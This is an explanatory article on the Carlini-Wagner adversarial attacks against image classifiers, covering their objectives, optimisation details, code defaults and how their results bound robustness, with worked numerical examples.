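# The Carlini-Wagner attacks (L2, L0 and L∞) and their use in testing the robustness of image classifiers

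## Adversarial examples and how an attack measures robustness

The Carlini-Wagner attacks are three algorithms that search for the smallest change to an image that makes a neural network give it a chosen wrong label. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, of the University of California, Berkeley, introduced them in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016). Each attack is named after the way it measures the size of a change (L2, L0 or L∞). Researchers use the attacks to find out how much an image must change before a classifier mislabels it, especially when testing whether a proposed defence works.

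### From pixels to a label

An image classifier is a function that takes in pixels and returns a label. A greyscale image is a list of numbers, one per pixel, usually on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A colour image has three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue. The classifier's layers use weights set during training to turn this list into one score per class, called a logit. A final step, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of them all. With three classes and logits of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1, the powers are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.11, and the probabilities are 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. The label is the class with the highest probability, which is also always the class with the highest logit.

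Most of the experiments use one of three collections of labelled pictures: MNIST (handwritten digits in greyscale, 28 by 28 pixels, ten classes), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs, ten classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs, 1,000 classes).

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a classifier gives it a wrong label. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues first reported them in deep networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). In one of their MNIST experiments, changes with a typical size of about 0.06 per pixel, computed for one small network, reduced that network's accuracy to 0%. Random noise about sixteen times larger made the digits hardly readable to a person but only reduced accuracy to 51%. Harmful changes are rare among all the possible small ones, so finding them takes a search, and an attack is an algorithm that carries it out.

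An attack can be targeted or untargeted. *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) defines both formally for a classifier g, an original image x and a changed image x′ that must be within a distance ε of x. A targeted attack needs g(x′) = t for a class t that the attacker chose beforehand, while an untargeted attack accepts any g(x′) ≠ g(x). Targeted attacks are harder, since any targeted success is also an untargeted one. The Carlini-Wagner attacks are targeted, but running one against every wrong class and keeping the result closest to x gives an untargeted attack, though this is slow.

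They also assume white-box access, meaning the attacker knows the network's architecture and all its weights. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) also lists weaker attackers, including one who can only submit inputs and read the outputs, and one who only has some past inputs and outputs. Carlini and Wagner still call the white-box assumption realistic, because an outsider with query access can train a substitute network, attack it, and use the resulting adversarial examples against the original. White-box access lets the attacker compute the gradient, a list of numbers giving, for each pixel, how fast some quantity (usually the training loss) rises as that pixel's value increases.

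### Three ways to measure a change

Which change is smallest depends on how distance is measured. L0, L2 and L∞ are all computed from the pixel-by-pixel differences between the two images. L0 counts the pixels that differ. L2 is Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences. L∞ is the largest single difference.

Take a greyscale image of four pixels, (0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 0.4), and change two of them to get (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.4). The differences are +0.3, 0, −0.4 and 0. So L0 is 2, L2 is √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5, and L∞ is 0.4. Now brighten all four pixels of the original by 0.1 instead:

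| Change to the image | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two pixels, by +0.3 and −0.4 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| All four pixels, by +0.1 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The faint overall brightening is the larger change under L0 but by far the smaller one under L2 and L∞. An attack that minimises L0 therefore tends to change a few pixels conspicuously, while one that minimises L∞ may change the whole image slightly.

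For colour images, L0 can count either pixels or individual colour values. Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once if any of its three colour values has changed, while the attack by Papernot's group counts each changed value separately. A pixel with all three values changed therefore adds 1 to the total under the first rule and 3 under the second, so L0 figures from different papers can differ by up to a factor of three for this reason alone. L2 and L∞ use all the colour values.

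None of the three distances matches human perception well, as Carlini and Wagner acknowledge. Shifting an image sideways by one pixel is barely visible but can produce a large distance under all three. They stayed in use largely because researchers had already used them to report results for earlier attacks and defences.

### The attacks that came before

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) grew out of an argument about linear models. Suppose a model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Move every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, and all the tiny shifts push the sum the same way. With 1,000 inputs, an average weight size of 0.5 and ε = 0.01, the sum moves by 5, though no single input has moved by more than 0.01. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed that neural networks are linear enough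 for the same trick to work, with the sign of the gradient standing in for the sign of the weight:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

Here J is the training loss for the true label y, and ∇ₓ J is its gradient with respect to the pixels. FGSM takes an image, its label and ε, computes one gradient, and returns one image in which essentially every pixel has changed by ε. The targeted version replaces y with the target class and the plus sign with a minus sign. On ImageNet, Goodfellow and colleagues used ε = 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record, to change the label that the network GoogLeNet gave to a photograph.

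The basic iterative method (BIM), from Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, repeats that step at a smaller size α and recomputes the gradient each time:

x₀ = x,  xₙ₊₁ = Clip( xₙ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(xₙ, y)) )

Clip keeps each pixel within ε of its original value and between 0 and 1. With ε = 0.03, a pixel that starts at 0.50 stays between 0.47 and 0.53. BIM takes the image, the label, ε, α and a number of steps, and returns one image within L∞ distance ε of the original. Kurakin and colleagues moved each pixel by one brightness level out of 255 per step, and took 10 steps when ε was 8 levels and 20 when it was 16.

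Neither formula includes a check that the label has changed, so the resulting image may still be classified correctly. Kurakin and colleagues warn of this before describing their methods.

Three other attacks had been published by 2016. The L-BFGS attack of Szegedy and colleagues, named after the general-purpose optimiser it uses, minimises a weighted sum of the size of the change and the loss for the target class, and searches over the weight. DeepFool (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) treats the network as linear around the current image, moves to the nearest class boundary under that approximation, and repeats until the label changes. The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) of Papernot and colleagues ranks pixels by how much changing them favours the target class over the others, alters the top-ranked ones by a large amount, and continues until it succeeds or reaches a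 limit on the number of altered pixels.

### What a success proves, and a failure does not

Every image has a nearest adversarial example, at an unknown distance d*. If an attack returns an adversarial example at distance d, then d* is at most d. This upper bound is certain, and anyone can confirm it by running the changed image through the network. If the attack returns nothing, d* could still have any value. The attack may have failed because the network is robust or because the search was inadequate, and the reported result is the same in both cases.

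So a weak attack can't reveal that a network is weak. It returns large distances or no adversarial examples at all, as a good attack would on a robust network. The problem persists with AutoAttack, the fixed set of four attacks behind a widely used ranking of defences. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) points out that AutoAttack offers no way to tell how close its results are to the worst case.

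Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues show that a network's measured robustness can depend heavily on the choice of attack. They measured the average L2 change needed to fool GoogLeNet, as a fraction of the L2 size of the image. The result was 0.047 with FGSM and 0.0019 with DeepFool, about 25 times smaller. Part of that gap comes from the set-up, because FGSM was never designed for L2 and they gave it a single ε for all images, large enough to fool the network on 90% of them. The results of a second experiment are harder to attribute to the set-up. They trained a CIFAR-10 network further on FGSM examples and tracked its robustness with both attacks. The DeepFool measurements showed a loss of robustness after the first extra pass through the data. The FGSM measurements did not show this loss, and they later exaggerated the effect of the training.

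It is usually impossible to tell how loose the bound from a good attack is, because d* is unknown. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) addressed this by using a network small enough to analyse completely, with fewer than 100 hidden neurons. The study used Reluplex, a program that either proves that no adversarial example exists within a given distance or produces one, and found the minimum distance by repeatedly halving the search range. Ten MNIST digits with nine wrong classes each gave 90 cases, and Reluplex finished 38 of them under L∞. In those 38, the Carlini-Wagner method, adapted to L∞, found adversarial examples at an average distance of 0.042, compared with a true minimum of 0.038. The gap averaged about 12% per case, but in many instances the true nearest example was 30% or 40% closer than the attack's best, because the search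 had stopped at a local minimum. The attack's distances were larger on average in the 52 cases that timed out, and it is still unknown how tight the bound is for those.

Proofs of this kind give a lower bound on d*, which attacks cannot do. They also require a great deal of computation. The underlying problem is NP-complete, and Carlini and colleagues could handle only networks of a few hundred nodes. For networks of practical size, evaluators therefore relied on attacks and hoped they were strong enough.

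Some tests can at least reveal when an attack is too weak to measure robustness. The checklist in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) includes checking whether the attack succeeds more often as the allowed distortion grows, and whether the classifier's accuracy falls to the level of random guessing when the distortion is very large. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) adds a test that runs the same attack on a near-copy of the defended network with an adversarial example planted in it. If the attack misses the planted example, its failure on the real network is little evidence of robustness. An attack that finds the planted example has met only a minimum standard and may still be too weak to measure the real network's robustness.

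### Smallest change or fixed limit

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) sorts gradient-based attacks into two families. A fixed-budget attack, such as FGSM or BIM, looks for a misclassification within a maximum distortion ε, and either succeeds or fails on each image. The result is usually reported as the success rate at ε or its complement, robust accuracy, which is the share of images the network still classifies correctly when an attack may change them by up to ε. A minimum-norm attack, such as L-BFGS, DeepFool or the Carlini-Wagner attacks, has no preset limit and looks for the smallest distortion that succeeds. These attacks return a distance for each image, and evaluators report the mean or median.

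The distances found by a minimum-norm attack give more information than the success rate of a fixed-budget attack. Suppose a minimum-norm attack on five correctly classified images succeeds at distances of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.08. The median is 0.03. Robust accuracy at any ε is the share of images whose distance exceeds ε, so it is 80% at 0.01, 40% at 0.03, 20% at 0.05 and zero at 0.08. One run gives the whole curve of robust accuracy against ε, while an equally strong fixed-budget attack at ε = 0.03 would give only the 40% figure. Each distance is an upper bound on the smallest distance that would change the classification, so the curve is an upper bound on true robust accuracy.

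The curves of two defences can cross, so their ranking can depend on ε. When Scionis and colleagues changed ε from the benchmark's usual value, 17 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places under L2. Using a single ε makes sense if there is a real limit to test against, which is rare in image classification. A fixed-budget attack can also imitate a minimum-norm one by trying many values of ε and keeping the smallest that succeeds. Carlini and Wagner did this with FGSM and BIM to compare them with their own attacks.

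### The defence that prompted the attacks

Carlini and Wagner targeted defensive distillation, which trains a network on the softened output probabilities of another network of the same design. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, tested this defence with 100 images per dataset, each pushed towards all nine wrong classes. The attack, JSMA, stopped once it had changed more than 112 input values (on MNIST, one pixel in seven). Distillation cut the attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10, while accuracy on unaltered images changed by less than 1.4 percentage points.

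Carlini and Wagner quote the MNIST result as a fall in the attack's success rate from 95% to 0.5%. That was remarkable for a defence that needed only some retraining, but it covered only one algorithm, JSMA, under one distance metric. Either distilled networks had very few adversarial examples nearby, or JSMA could no longer find them. Carlini and Wagner built three stronger attacks to find out which, and all three succeeded every time on distilled MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks.

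## The L2 attack: objective, pixel limits and the search for the constant

The other two attacks build on CW L2, since CW L0 runs it repeatedly as a subroutine and CW L∞ uses its penalty term. The CW L2 objective, a distance plus a weighted penalty, takes its form from the L-BFGS attack. Carlini and Wagner kept that form and tried alternatives for each part.

### From a constraint to a penalty

Start with an image x, made up of n pixel values, and a target class t. The attack looks for the change δ that solves this problem:

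minimise ‖δ‖₂²  such that C(x + δ) = t and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

C is the label the network gives, and ‖δ‖₂² is the squared L2 distance. Squaring the distance simplifies the gradient without affecting which change is smallest.

The condition on the label is what makes the problem hard. Gradient descent needs a quantity that improves a little with each small step in the right direction. A label stays the same until the image crosses a class boundary and then switches all at once. So Carlini and Wagner replace the condition with a function f that should be zero or negative when the network outputs t and positive when it doesn't. They then add f to the quantity they minimise:

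minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)  such that x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

The constant c is a positive number that sets how heavily the objective penalizes missing the target, relative to distance. For some value of c, the best solution to this problem is also the best solution to the original one. The attack has to search for that value, and gradient descent may not reach the best solution even with the right c.

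The f they settled on uses the logit margin, which is the highest logit among the other classes minus the target's logit:

f(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

Z(x′)ᵢ is the logit of class i for the changed image x′. If three classes have logits of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 and the third is the target, the margin is 2.0 − 0.1 = 1.9, and f is the same. If the attack then shifts the logits to 1.2, 0.9 and 1.3, the margin falls to −0.1 and the classifier chooses the target. With κ = 0, f stops at zero, so the attack has only the distance left to reduce.

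The confidence parameter κ sets where f stops falling. With κ = 5, f falls until the target's logit exceeds the largest other logit by 5. The attack returns an image that the network misclassifies with higher confidence, but that is usually farther from the original. Carlini and Wagner set κ to 0 when they measure distances and raise it when they want adversarial examples that also fool a second network.

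In the instructions published with the attack code, Carlini (2016) asks users to supply a network without its softmax layer. If someone leaves the softmax in, the code minimises a margin between probabilities, which is a much worse choice, as the comparison of seven functions below shows.

### What the constant does

The effect of c is easiest to see on a linear classifier. Suppose the logit margin at the original image is m = 1.5 and its gradient with respect to the pixels has length 3. Moving the image a distance s in the direction that lowers the margin fastest reduces it by 3s. The two classes tie when the margin reaches zero at s = m/3 = 0.5, so the nearest adversarial examples lie just beyond an L2 distance of 0.5.

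The attack minimises

s² + c · max(1.5 − 3s, 0)

Before the image reaches the boundary, the slope of this expression is 2s − 3c, which is zero at s = 1.5c. With c = 0.1, the minimum is at s = 0.15, where the margin is still 1.05. The attack fails because any further step would add more to the distance term than it takes off the penalty. With c = 0.2, the minimum is at s = 0.30, where the margin is 0.6. The minimum reaches the boundary only when 1.5c = 0.5, so c must be 2m/9, or about 0.33. For a gradient of length g, the threshold for c is 2m/g².

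In this example, the minimum stays at 0.5 for any c above the threshold, whether c is 1 or 100, because the penalty is zero from 0.5 onward.

The threshold differs for every image and target, and depends on the scale of the logits. Multiplying all the logits by ten does not change the network's labels, and the nearest adversarial example is still at 0.5. But m and g also become ten times larger, so the threshold drops to 0.033. The attack therefore searches for c separately for each image.

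In a real network, too large a c can make the attack settle on a larger change to the image than necessary. The gradient changes direction as the image moves, so the direction that lowers the margin fastest at the start may not lead to the nearest part of the boundary. With a large c, the distance term has little effect on the first steps, so gradient descent mainly reduces the margin and crosses the boundary wherever that leads. The distance term then pulls the image back towards the closest point on that part of the boundary, but another part may be much closer to the original. With a smaller c, both terms affect the steps from the beginning.

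Carlini and Wagner tested values of c from 0.01 to 100 on MNIST. Below 0.1 the attack rarely succeeded. Above 1 it always succeeded, but the adversarial examples were farther from the original images. They recommend the smallest c that works. This choice gave a distance within 5% of that for the best c in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98%.

### Seven candidates for f

Carlini and Wagner compared seven functions on 1,000 random MNIST instances, and the logit margin performed best. For each instance, they ran 20 steps of binary search over c, with 10,000 iterations of gradient descent at each step. The table shows their results for the average case, in which the target t is a random wrong class. These results use a tanh substitution (explained in the next part) to keep pixels in range. F is a probability after the softmax and Z is a logit. "Max" alone means the highest value among the classes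 other than t, and softplus(y) = log(1 + eʸ) is a smooth version of max(y, 0).

| Function | Formula as printed | Mean L2 of successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| f1, cross-entropy | −loss + 1 | 4.35 | 100% |
| f2, probability margin | max(Max F − Fₜ, 0) | 3.22 | 44% |
| f3, smooth probability margin | softplus(Max F − Fₜ) − log 2 | 3.47 | 44% |
| f4, shortfall from 0.5 | max(0.5 − Fₜ, 0) | 4.03 | 55% |
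| f5, log of probability | −log(2Fₜ − 2) | 3.58 | 100% |
| f6, logit margin | max(Max Z − Zₜ, 0) | 3.47 | 100% |
| f7, smooth logit margin | softplus(Max Z − Zₜ) − log 2 | 3.53 | 100% |

The means exclude failed attacks, which makes the functions that failed often look better than they are. The probability margin f2 has the lowest mean, but it succeeded on only 44% of instances, presumably the easier ones. Against the hardest target class for each image, its success rate was 18%. Among the functions that always succeeded, f6 gave the smallest distances, with f7 close behind. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss and the penalty most often suggested for earlier attacks, had a mean 25% higher than that of f6. The order of the seven functions was the same on CIFAR-10.

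The paper's text calls cross-entropy the worst of the seven, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. Cross-entropy did worse than f6 but never failed, while f2, f3 and f4 failed on about half the instances.

The distances listed in this comparison are most likely squared. In the paper's final evaluation, CW L2 has an average distance of 1.76 on MNIST for random targets, about half the 3.47 listed here for the same objective. The square of 1.76 is 3.1, which is much closer, and the figures for the easiest and hardest targets match about as well. If so, cross-entropy's disadvantage in actual distance is about 12% rather than 25%.

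No value of c works well when the objective uses probabilities, because a probability near 0 barely responds to a small change in the logits. Suppose there are two classes and the target's logit is 14 below the other's. The target's probability is then 1/(1 + e¹⁴), or about 0.0000008, and a small reduction in the gap raises it by only about 0.0000008 times the reduction. At the boundary, where both probabilities are 0.5, the same reduction raises it by 0.25 times the reduction, which is about 300,000 times as much.

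Real networks behave similarly. Along the straight line from an original image to its adversarial example, the target class's logit rises almost linearly, so its probability follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at the start. Carlini and Wagner report an average gradient of about 2⁻²⁰ around the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example.

No fixed c works at both ends of that path. At a distance of 0.5, the squared distance has a slope of 1, so if the gradient of f is only 2⁻²⁰, c has to be more than a million to push the image farther. The average c for f4 was in fact about 10⁶. Near the boundary, though, the gradient is about half a million times larger. With the same c, the f term then far outweighs the distance term, and gradient descent overshoots. With a smaller c, the image hardly leaves its starting point. The logit margin avoids this problem because its gradient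 stays roughly the same size all the way.

The paper extends this argument to cross-entropy, where it fits less well. Cross-entropy for target class t is −log Fₜ, and the logarithm cancels out the flatness of Fₜ. In the two-class example, its slope with respect to the margin only halves, from almost 1 at a margin of 14 to 0.5 at the boundary, which is consistent with cross-entropy's 100% success rate. An earlier draft of the paper gives a more convincing reason for the larger distances. Cross-entropy keeps falling after the label has changed, so gradient descent can carry the image well into the target class, while f6 is flat beyond the boundary.

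The formulas for f1 and f5 are misprinted in the paper. By the paper's definition, f should be zero or negative exactly when the classifier assigns the image to the target class, but neither formula meets this condition. As the target's probability approaches 1, the loss approaches 0 and f1 approaches +1. When the target is very unlikely, f1 is negative, so minimising it would drive the image away from the target class. In f5, the probability Fₜ can't exceed 1, so 2Fₜ − 2 is never positive and has no real logarithm.

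The draft defined both functions for untargeted attacks, using the probability of the true class, and in that form minimising them does favour misclassification. Carlini and Wagner probably introduced the errors when they rewrote the functions for a target class. The obvious corrections are loss − 1 and −log(2Fₜ). These differ only by a constant, so they have the same gradient and should give nearly the same distances. But the table lists 4.35 for one and 3.58 for the other, so it is unclear what the code minimised in at least one of those rows. The attack itself uses f6, whose formula is correct.

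### Keeping pixels between 0 and 1

Adding δ to an image can push pixel values outside the valid range from black to white. The optimiser used in the L-BFGS attack can enforce this range itself, but many others cannot, so Carlini and Wagner tested three ways to keep pixels within it.

Projected gradient descent takes a step and then clips every pixel back into range. This can go wrong with an optimiser that uses momentum, because clipping changes the image without updating the momentum. Clipped gradient descent lets the pixel variable leave the range and clips only the value that goes into f. The network receives 1.0 whether the variable is 1.3 or 1.2, so the gradient of f with respect to that variable is zero, and gradient descent gets no signal that lowering it might help.

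A change of variables makes clipping unnecessary. For each pixel value, the attack optimises an unrestricted number w and calculates the pixel from it:

x′ = ½ (tanh(w) + 1)

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1, so x′ always stays between 0 and 1. A w of 0 gives a pixel value of 0.5, a w of 1 gives 0.88, and a w of 3 gives 0.998. The complete objective of CW L2 has no constraints left:

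minimise over w:  ‖½(tanh(w) + 1) − x‖₂² + c · f(½(tanh(w) + 1))

The drawback is that very dark and very bright pixels change slowly. A small change in w changes the pixel value x′ by 2x′(1 − x′) times as much, a factor of 0.5 for mid-grey but only 0.02 for a pixel at 0.99. Pure black or white would need an infinite w, so the code in *l2_attack.py* (Carlini, 2016) shrinks the pixel range very slightly before converting pixels to w. A black background pixel in an MNIST digit then starts at about w = −7.6. With the default settings, the optimiser usually moves w by at most about 0.01 per iteration, so it needs nearly 500 iterations to lighten that pixel by one brightness level.

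The choice among the three methods made less difference than the choice of f. With the logit margin as f, all three succeeded every time in the average case. The mean distance was 3.47 with the tanh change of variables, 3.41 with projection and 4.11 with clipping inside the objective. Simple projection did just as well as the change of variables on these networks, so the attack's strength does not come from the latter. The practical advantage of the change of variables is that it works with any standard optimiser unchanged.

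### Adam, binary search and restarts

The attack uses the Adam optimiser, which sets a separate step size for each variable from running averages of its gradient and squared gradient. Carlini and Wagner also tried plain gradient descent, with and without momentum, and found adversarial examples as good as Adam's, but both methods took much longer (nearly ten times as long, according to the draft). Adam reached 95% of the optimum within 1,000 iterations in 92% of cases, so most of the 10,000 iterations in the comparison probably added little.

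Adam runs inside an outer loop that searches for c. Carlini's code begins with c = 0.001 and multiplies it by ten until the attack succeeds. It then tries the midpoint between the highest c that failed and the lowest that succeeded, and repeats this until it has used up its nine steps. On the linear classifier from earlier, where the threshold is 0.333, the search would go like this if every run reached its exact minimum:

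| Step | c | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | fails |
| 2 | 0.01 | fails |
| 3 | 0.1 | fails |
| 4 | 1 | succeeds |
| 5 | 0.55 | succeeds |
| 6 | 0.325 | fails |
| 7 | 0.438 | succeeds |
| 8 | 0.381 | succeeds |
| 9 | 0.353 | succeeds |

The last value is 6% above the threshold. Each step restarts from the original image and resets Adam's running averages. The code checks the label at every iteration and keeps the closest successful image from all nine steps, so a poor later run can't replace a better result from an earlier one.

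Gradient descent can get stuck in a local minimum, where every small step makes the objective worse although a better solution exists elsewhere. The paper's remedy is to also start the attack from several random points, drawn uniformly from a ball around the original image whose radius is the distance to the closest adversarial example found so far. In the draft, these restarts reduced the distortion by 12% on average. The attack code has no restarts and always begins at the original image, so without changes it is somewhat weaker than the attack described in the paper.

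### Rounding to 256 levels

The optimization so far lets a pixel take any value between 0 and 1, but an ordinary image file stores whole brightness levels from 0 to 255. Carlini and Wagner solve the continuous problem first and then round each value to the nearest level. If rounding weakens the attack too much, they use a greedy search to repair the image, changing one pixel value at a time from one whole level to another. They report that this search never failed, and their success rates count only images that still fool the classifier after rounding.

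Rounding disrupts the attack more on large images, because the same L2 distance spread over more pixels changes each one less. On MNIST, the average distance of 1.76 is equivalent to changing each of the 784 pixels by about 16 levels, so rounding makes little difference. On ImageNet, the average is 0.96 over 268,203 colour values. If the attack spread that change evenly, each value would move by just under half a level, and rounding would restore the original image exactly. Real changes are uneven, so some of the change survives rounding. But with κ = 0 the target class scores only barely higher than the next class, so losing even a little of the change can return the image to its original label.

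Bu, Duan and colleagues (2019), in *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem*, tested the released code on 100 ImageNet images. CW L2 succeeded on all of them before rounding and on 10% afterwards. DeepFool, tested on a different network, fell from 100% to 23%. BIM's success rate didn't fall, because it changes pixel values by whole levels. The released CW code does no rounding or repair, so the 10% figure doesn't contradict Carlini and Wagner's claim that their full procedure always works.

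A calculation by Bonnet, Furon and Bas (2020), in *What if Adversarial Samples were Digital Images?*, helps explain the size of the drop. Rounding shrinks a random change to an ImageNet-sized image when the change's typical size is below about 0.28 of a level per colour value. Carlini and Wagner's average distance for untargeted attacks on ImageNet is 0.32, or 0.16 of a level per colour value.

Bonnet and colleagues also propose a different repair, which rounds each colour value either up or down to the nearest level. To choose, the method weighs the added distortion against the effect on the classifier's loss, estimated from one gradient. It then searches for the weighting that gives the least distortion while keeping the image adversarial. This search took at most 18 extra runs of the network per image. Against ResNet-18, plain rounding ruined the results of CW L2, and this method almost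 completely restored them.

Unrounded results are acceptable for estimating how close the class boundary lies to an image, but they don't establish that someone could save the changed image as an ordinary file, upload it and fool the classifier.

### Published settings and code defaults

People who report a CW L2 result have often used far fewer iterations than the paper used to compare objectives. A short example in *test_attack.py* (Carlini, 2016) attacks one MNIST digit, targeting each of the nine wrong classes, with a tenth of the default number of iterations. The attack library CleverHans had even lower defaults, which a user quoted in the mailing list thread *implementing Carlini-Wagner attack* (2018).

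| | Paper's comparison of seven functions | Attack code, default | Sample script | CleverHans, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search steps over c | 20 | 9 | 9 | 5 |
| Iterations per step | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Most iterations per image and target | 200,000 | 90,000 | 9,000 | 5,000 |

By default, the attack code uses a learning rate of 0.01 and starts the search for c at 0.001, while CleverHans used a learning rate of 0.005 and started at 0.01. Both set κ to 0.

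Attacks labelled "CW L2" can therefore differ by a factor of forty in how much searching they do. According to Carlini's instructions, every setting trades the strength of the attack against its speed. A weaker search tends to return larger distances, so the distances in an evaluation are hard to interpret if the settings aren't reported.

Cutting the iterations from 10,000 to 1,000 is probably safe for an undefended network, because Adam converged quickly in the paper's tests. Cutting the search steps is riskier. If the search multiplies c by ten after each failure, as the original code does, five steps starting from 0.01 reach only c = 100. A network that needs a larger c will seem to have no adversarial examples, and if the attack first succeeds at c = 100, no steps remain to refine c. However, *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient Based L2 Adversarial Attacks* (2019) points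 out that CW L2 needs too many iterations to be practical for generating training data.

### Distances compared with DeepFool

DeepFool was the strongest L2 attack available for comparison. Carlini and Wagner wrote their own implementation of it and ran both attacks on undefended networks, using the first 1,000 test images from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 1,000 ImageNet images that Inception v3 classified correctly. DeepFool is untargeted, so it is fairest to compare it with CW L2's best case, where the target is the wrong class that takes the smallest change to reach. Both attacks succeeded every time.

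| Mean L2 distance | DeepFool | CW L2, easiest target | CW L2, average target | CW L2, hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.11 | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.85 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| ImageNet | 0.91 | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 |

DeepFool's distances were 1.6 times as large as CW L2's on MNIST, 2.8 times on ImageNet and 5 times on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, CW L2 reached even the hardest target class with a smaller change than DeepFool needed to reach any wrong class. Testing the CIFAR-10 network with DeepFool alone would have overestimated the distance to the nearest adversarial example at least fivefold on average.

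Part of CW L2's advantage over DeepFool comes from using more computation. DeepFool stops as soon as the label changes, while CW L2 keeps shrinking the perturbation for thousands of iterations. The best-case figures for MNIST and CIFAR-10 also require a separate attack on each of the nine wrong classes. The extra computation hardly matters for measuring robustness, because a smaller distance gives a tighter upper bound on the smallest perturbation that changes the label.

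The draft compared CW L2 with the L-BFGS attack instead, on somewhat different networks and with random targets. The mean distance was 1.51 for CW L2 and 3.24 for L-BFGS on MNIST, 0.31 and 3.13 on CIFAR-10, and 0.37 and 0.80 on ImageNet. L-BFGS also failed on 17% of the CIFAR-10 images and 18% of the ImageNet ones, while CW L2 never failed. The two attacks share the same outline, so the gap comes from the penalty function, the optimiser and how thoroughly each attack searches.

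## The L0 and L∞ attacks

The L2 attack can use gradient descent because the squared distance shrinks a little whenever the change to any one pixel shrinks. The L0 and L∞ distances lack this property, so Carlini and Wagner needed a different workaround for each.

### Why L0 gives gradient descent nothing to follow

If an attack has changed a pixel by 0.4, reducing that change to 0.3, or even to 0.01, leaves L0 unchanged because the pixel still differs from the original. L0 drops by one only when the change reaches zero. Its gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent can't be used to find which pixels to restore. Trying every combination is also infeasible, since there are about 10³³ ways to choose 16 pixels from the 784 in an MNIST image.

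One way out is to replace the count with a smooth approximation, as *σ-Zero*, an L0 attack published in 2025, does. Carlini and Wagner kept the exact count and looked for the important pixels by elimination:

1. Run CW L2, but let it change only the pixels in an allowed set. At the start, this set contains every pixel.
2. If CW L2 succeeds, score each allowed pixel by multiplying its change by the gradient of the penalty f with respect to that pixel.
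3. Freeze the pixel with the lowest score. It goes back to its original value and leaves the allowed set for good.
4. Return to step 1, starting from the last adversarial example instead of the original image.
5. When CW L2 fails, return the last adversarial example it found.

The gradient measures how sensitive the penalty is to a pixel's value. Multiplying it by the change in that value gives an estimate of how much the pixel contributed to the misclassification.

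### Two rounds on four pixels

Take four grey pixels and a classifier whose logit margin is 1.8 on the original image. The margin changes linearly with each pixel, and the attack succeeds when it reaches zero. If CW L2 finds the closest solution each time, the first two rounds look like this (scores are sizes, ignoring the sign):

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original value | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
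| Gradient of the margin | −3 | −1 | −4 | +2 |
| Change in round 1 | +0.30 | +0.10 | +0.10 | −0.20 |
| Score in round 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Change in round 2 | +0.32 | frozen | +0.10 | −0.22 |
| Score in round 2 | 0.97 | frozen | 0.40 | 0.43 |

In round 1, pixels 2 and 3 change by the same amount. Pixel 3 is already at 1.0 and can't rise further, but the margin is four times as sensitive to it as to pixel 2, so its change contributes four times as much. Pixel 2 has the lowest score, so the attack returns it to 0.2. In round 2, pixels 1 and 4 change slightly more to make up for losing pixel 2's contribution. Pixel 3 now has the lowest score, so the attack freezes it next.

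The third round succeeds with changes of +0.42 to pixel 1 and −0.28 to pixel 4, and the attack freezes pixel 4. The fourth round fails because pixel 1 can rise by at most 0.5, which would lower the margin by only 1.5. The attack therefore returns the image from round 3, with an L0 distance of 2. Its L2 distance is 0.50, up from 0.39 in round 1, because two pixels must now lower the margin as much as four did before.

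Ranking pixels only by the size of their change would be simpler, and would have left pixels 2 and 3 tied in round 1. Carlini and Wagner tried this and got L0 distances 1.5 times as high.

The attack never returns a frozen pixel to the allowed set, so it cannot correct an early mistake. The final set may therefore be larger than the smallest one that would work.

### How the L0 code differs from the paper

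The paper's formula for choosing which pixel to freeze has a sign problem. It picks the pixel with the smallest product of gradient and change, but a helpful change moves against the gradient, so its product is negative. In the example, the products in round 1 are −0.9, −0.1, −0.4 and −0.4, so the formula would freeze pixel 1, the most useful of the four. The code in *l0_attack.py* (Carlini, 2016) multiplies absolute values instead, which freezes pixels in the order the paper describes.

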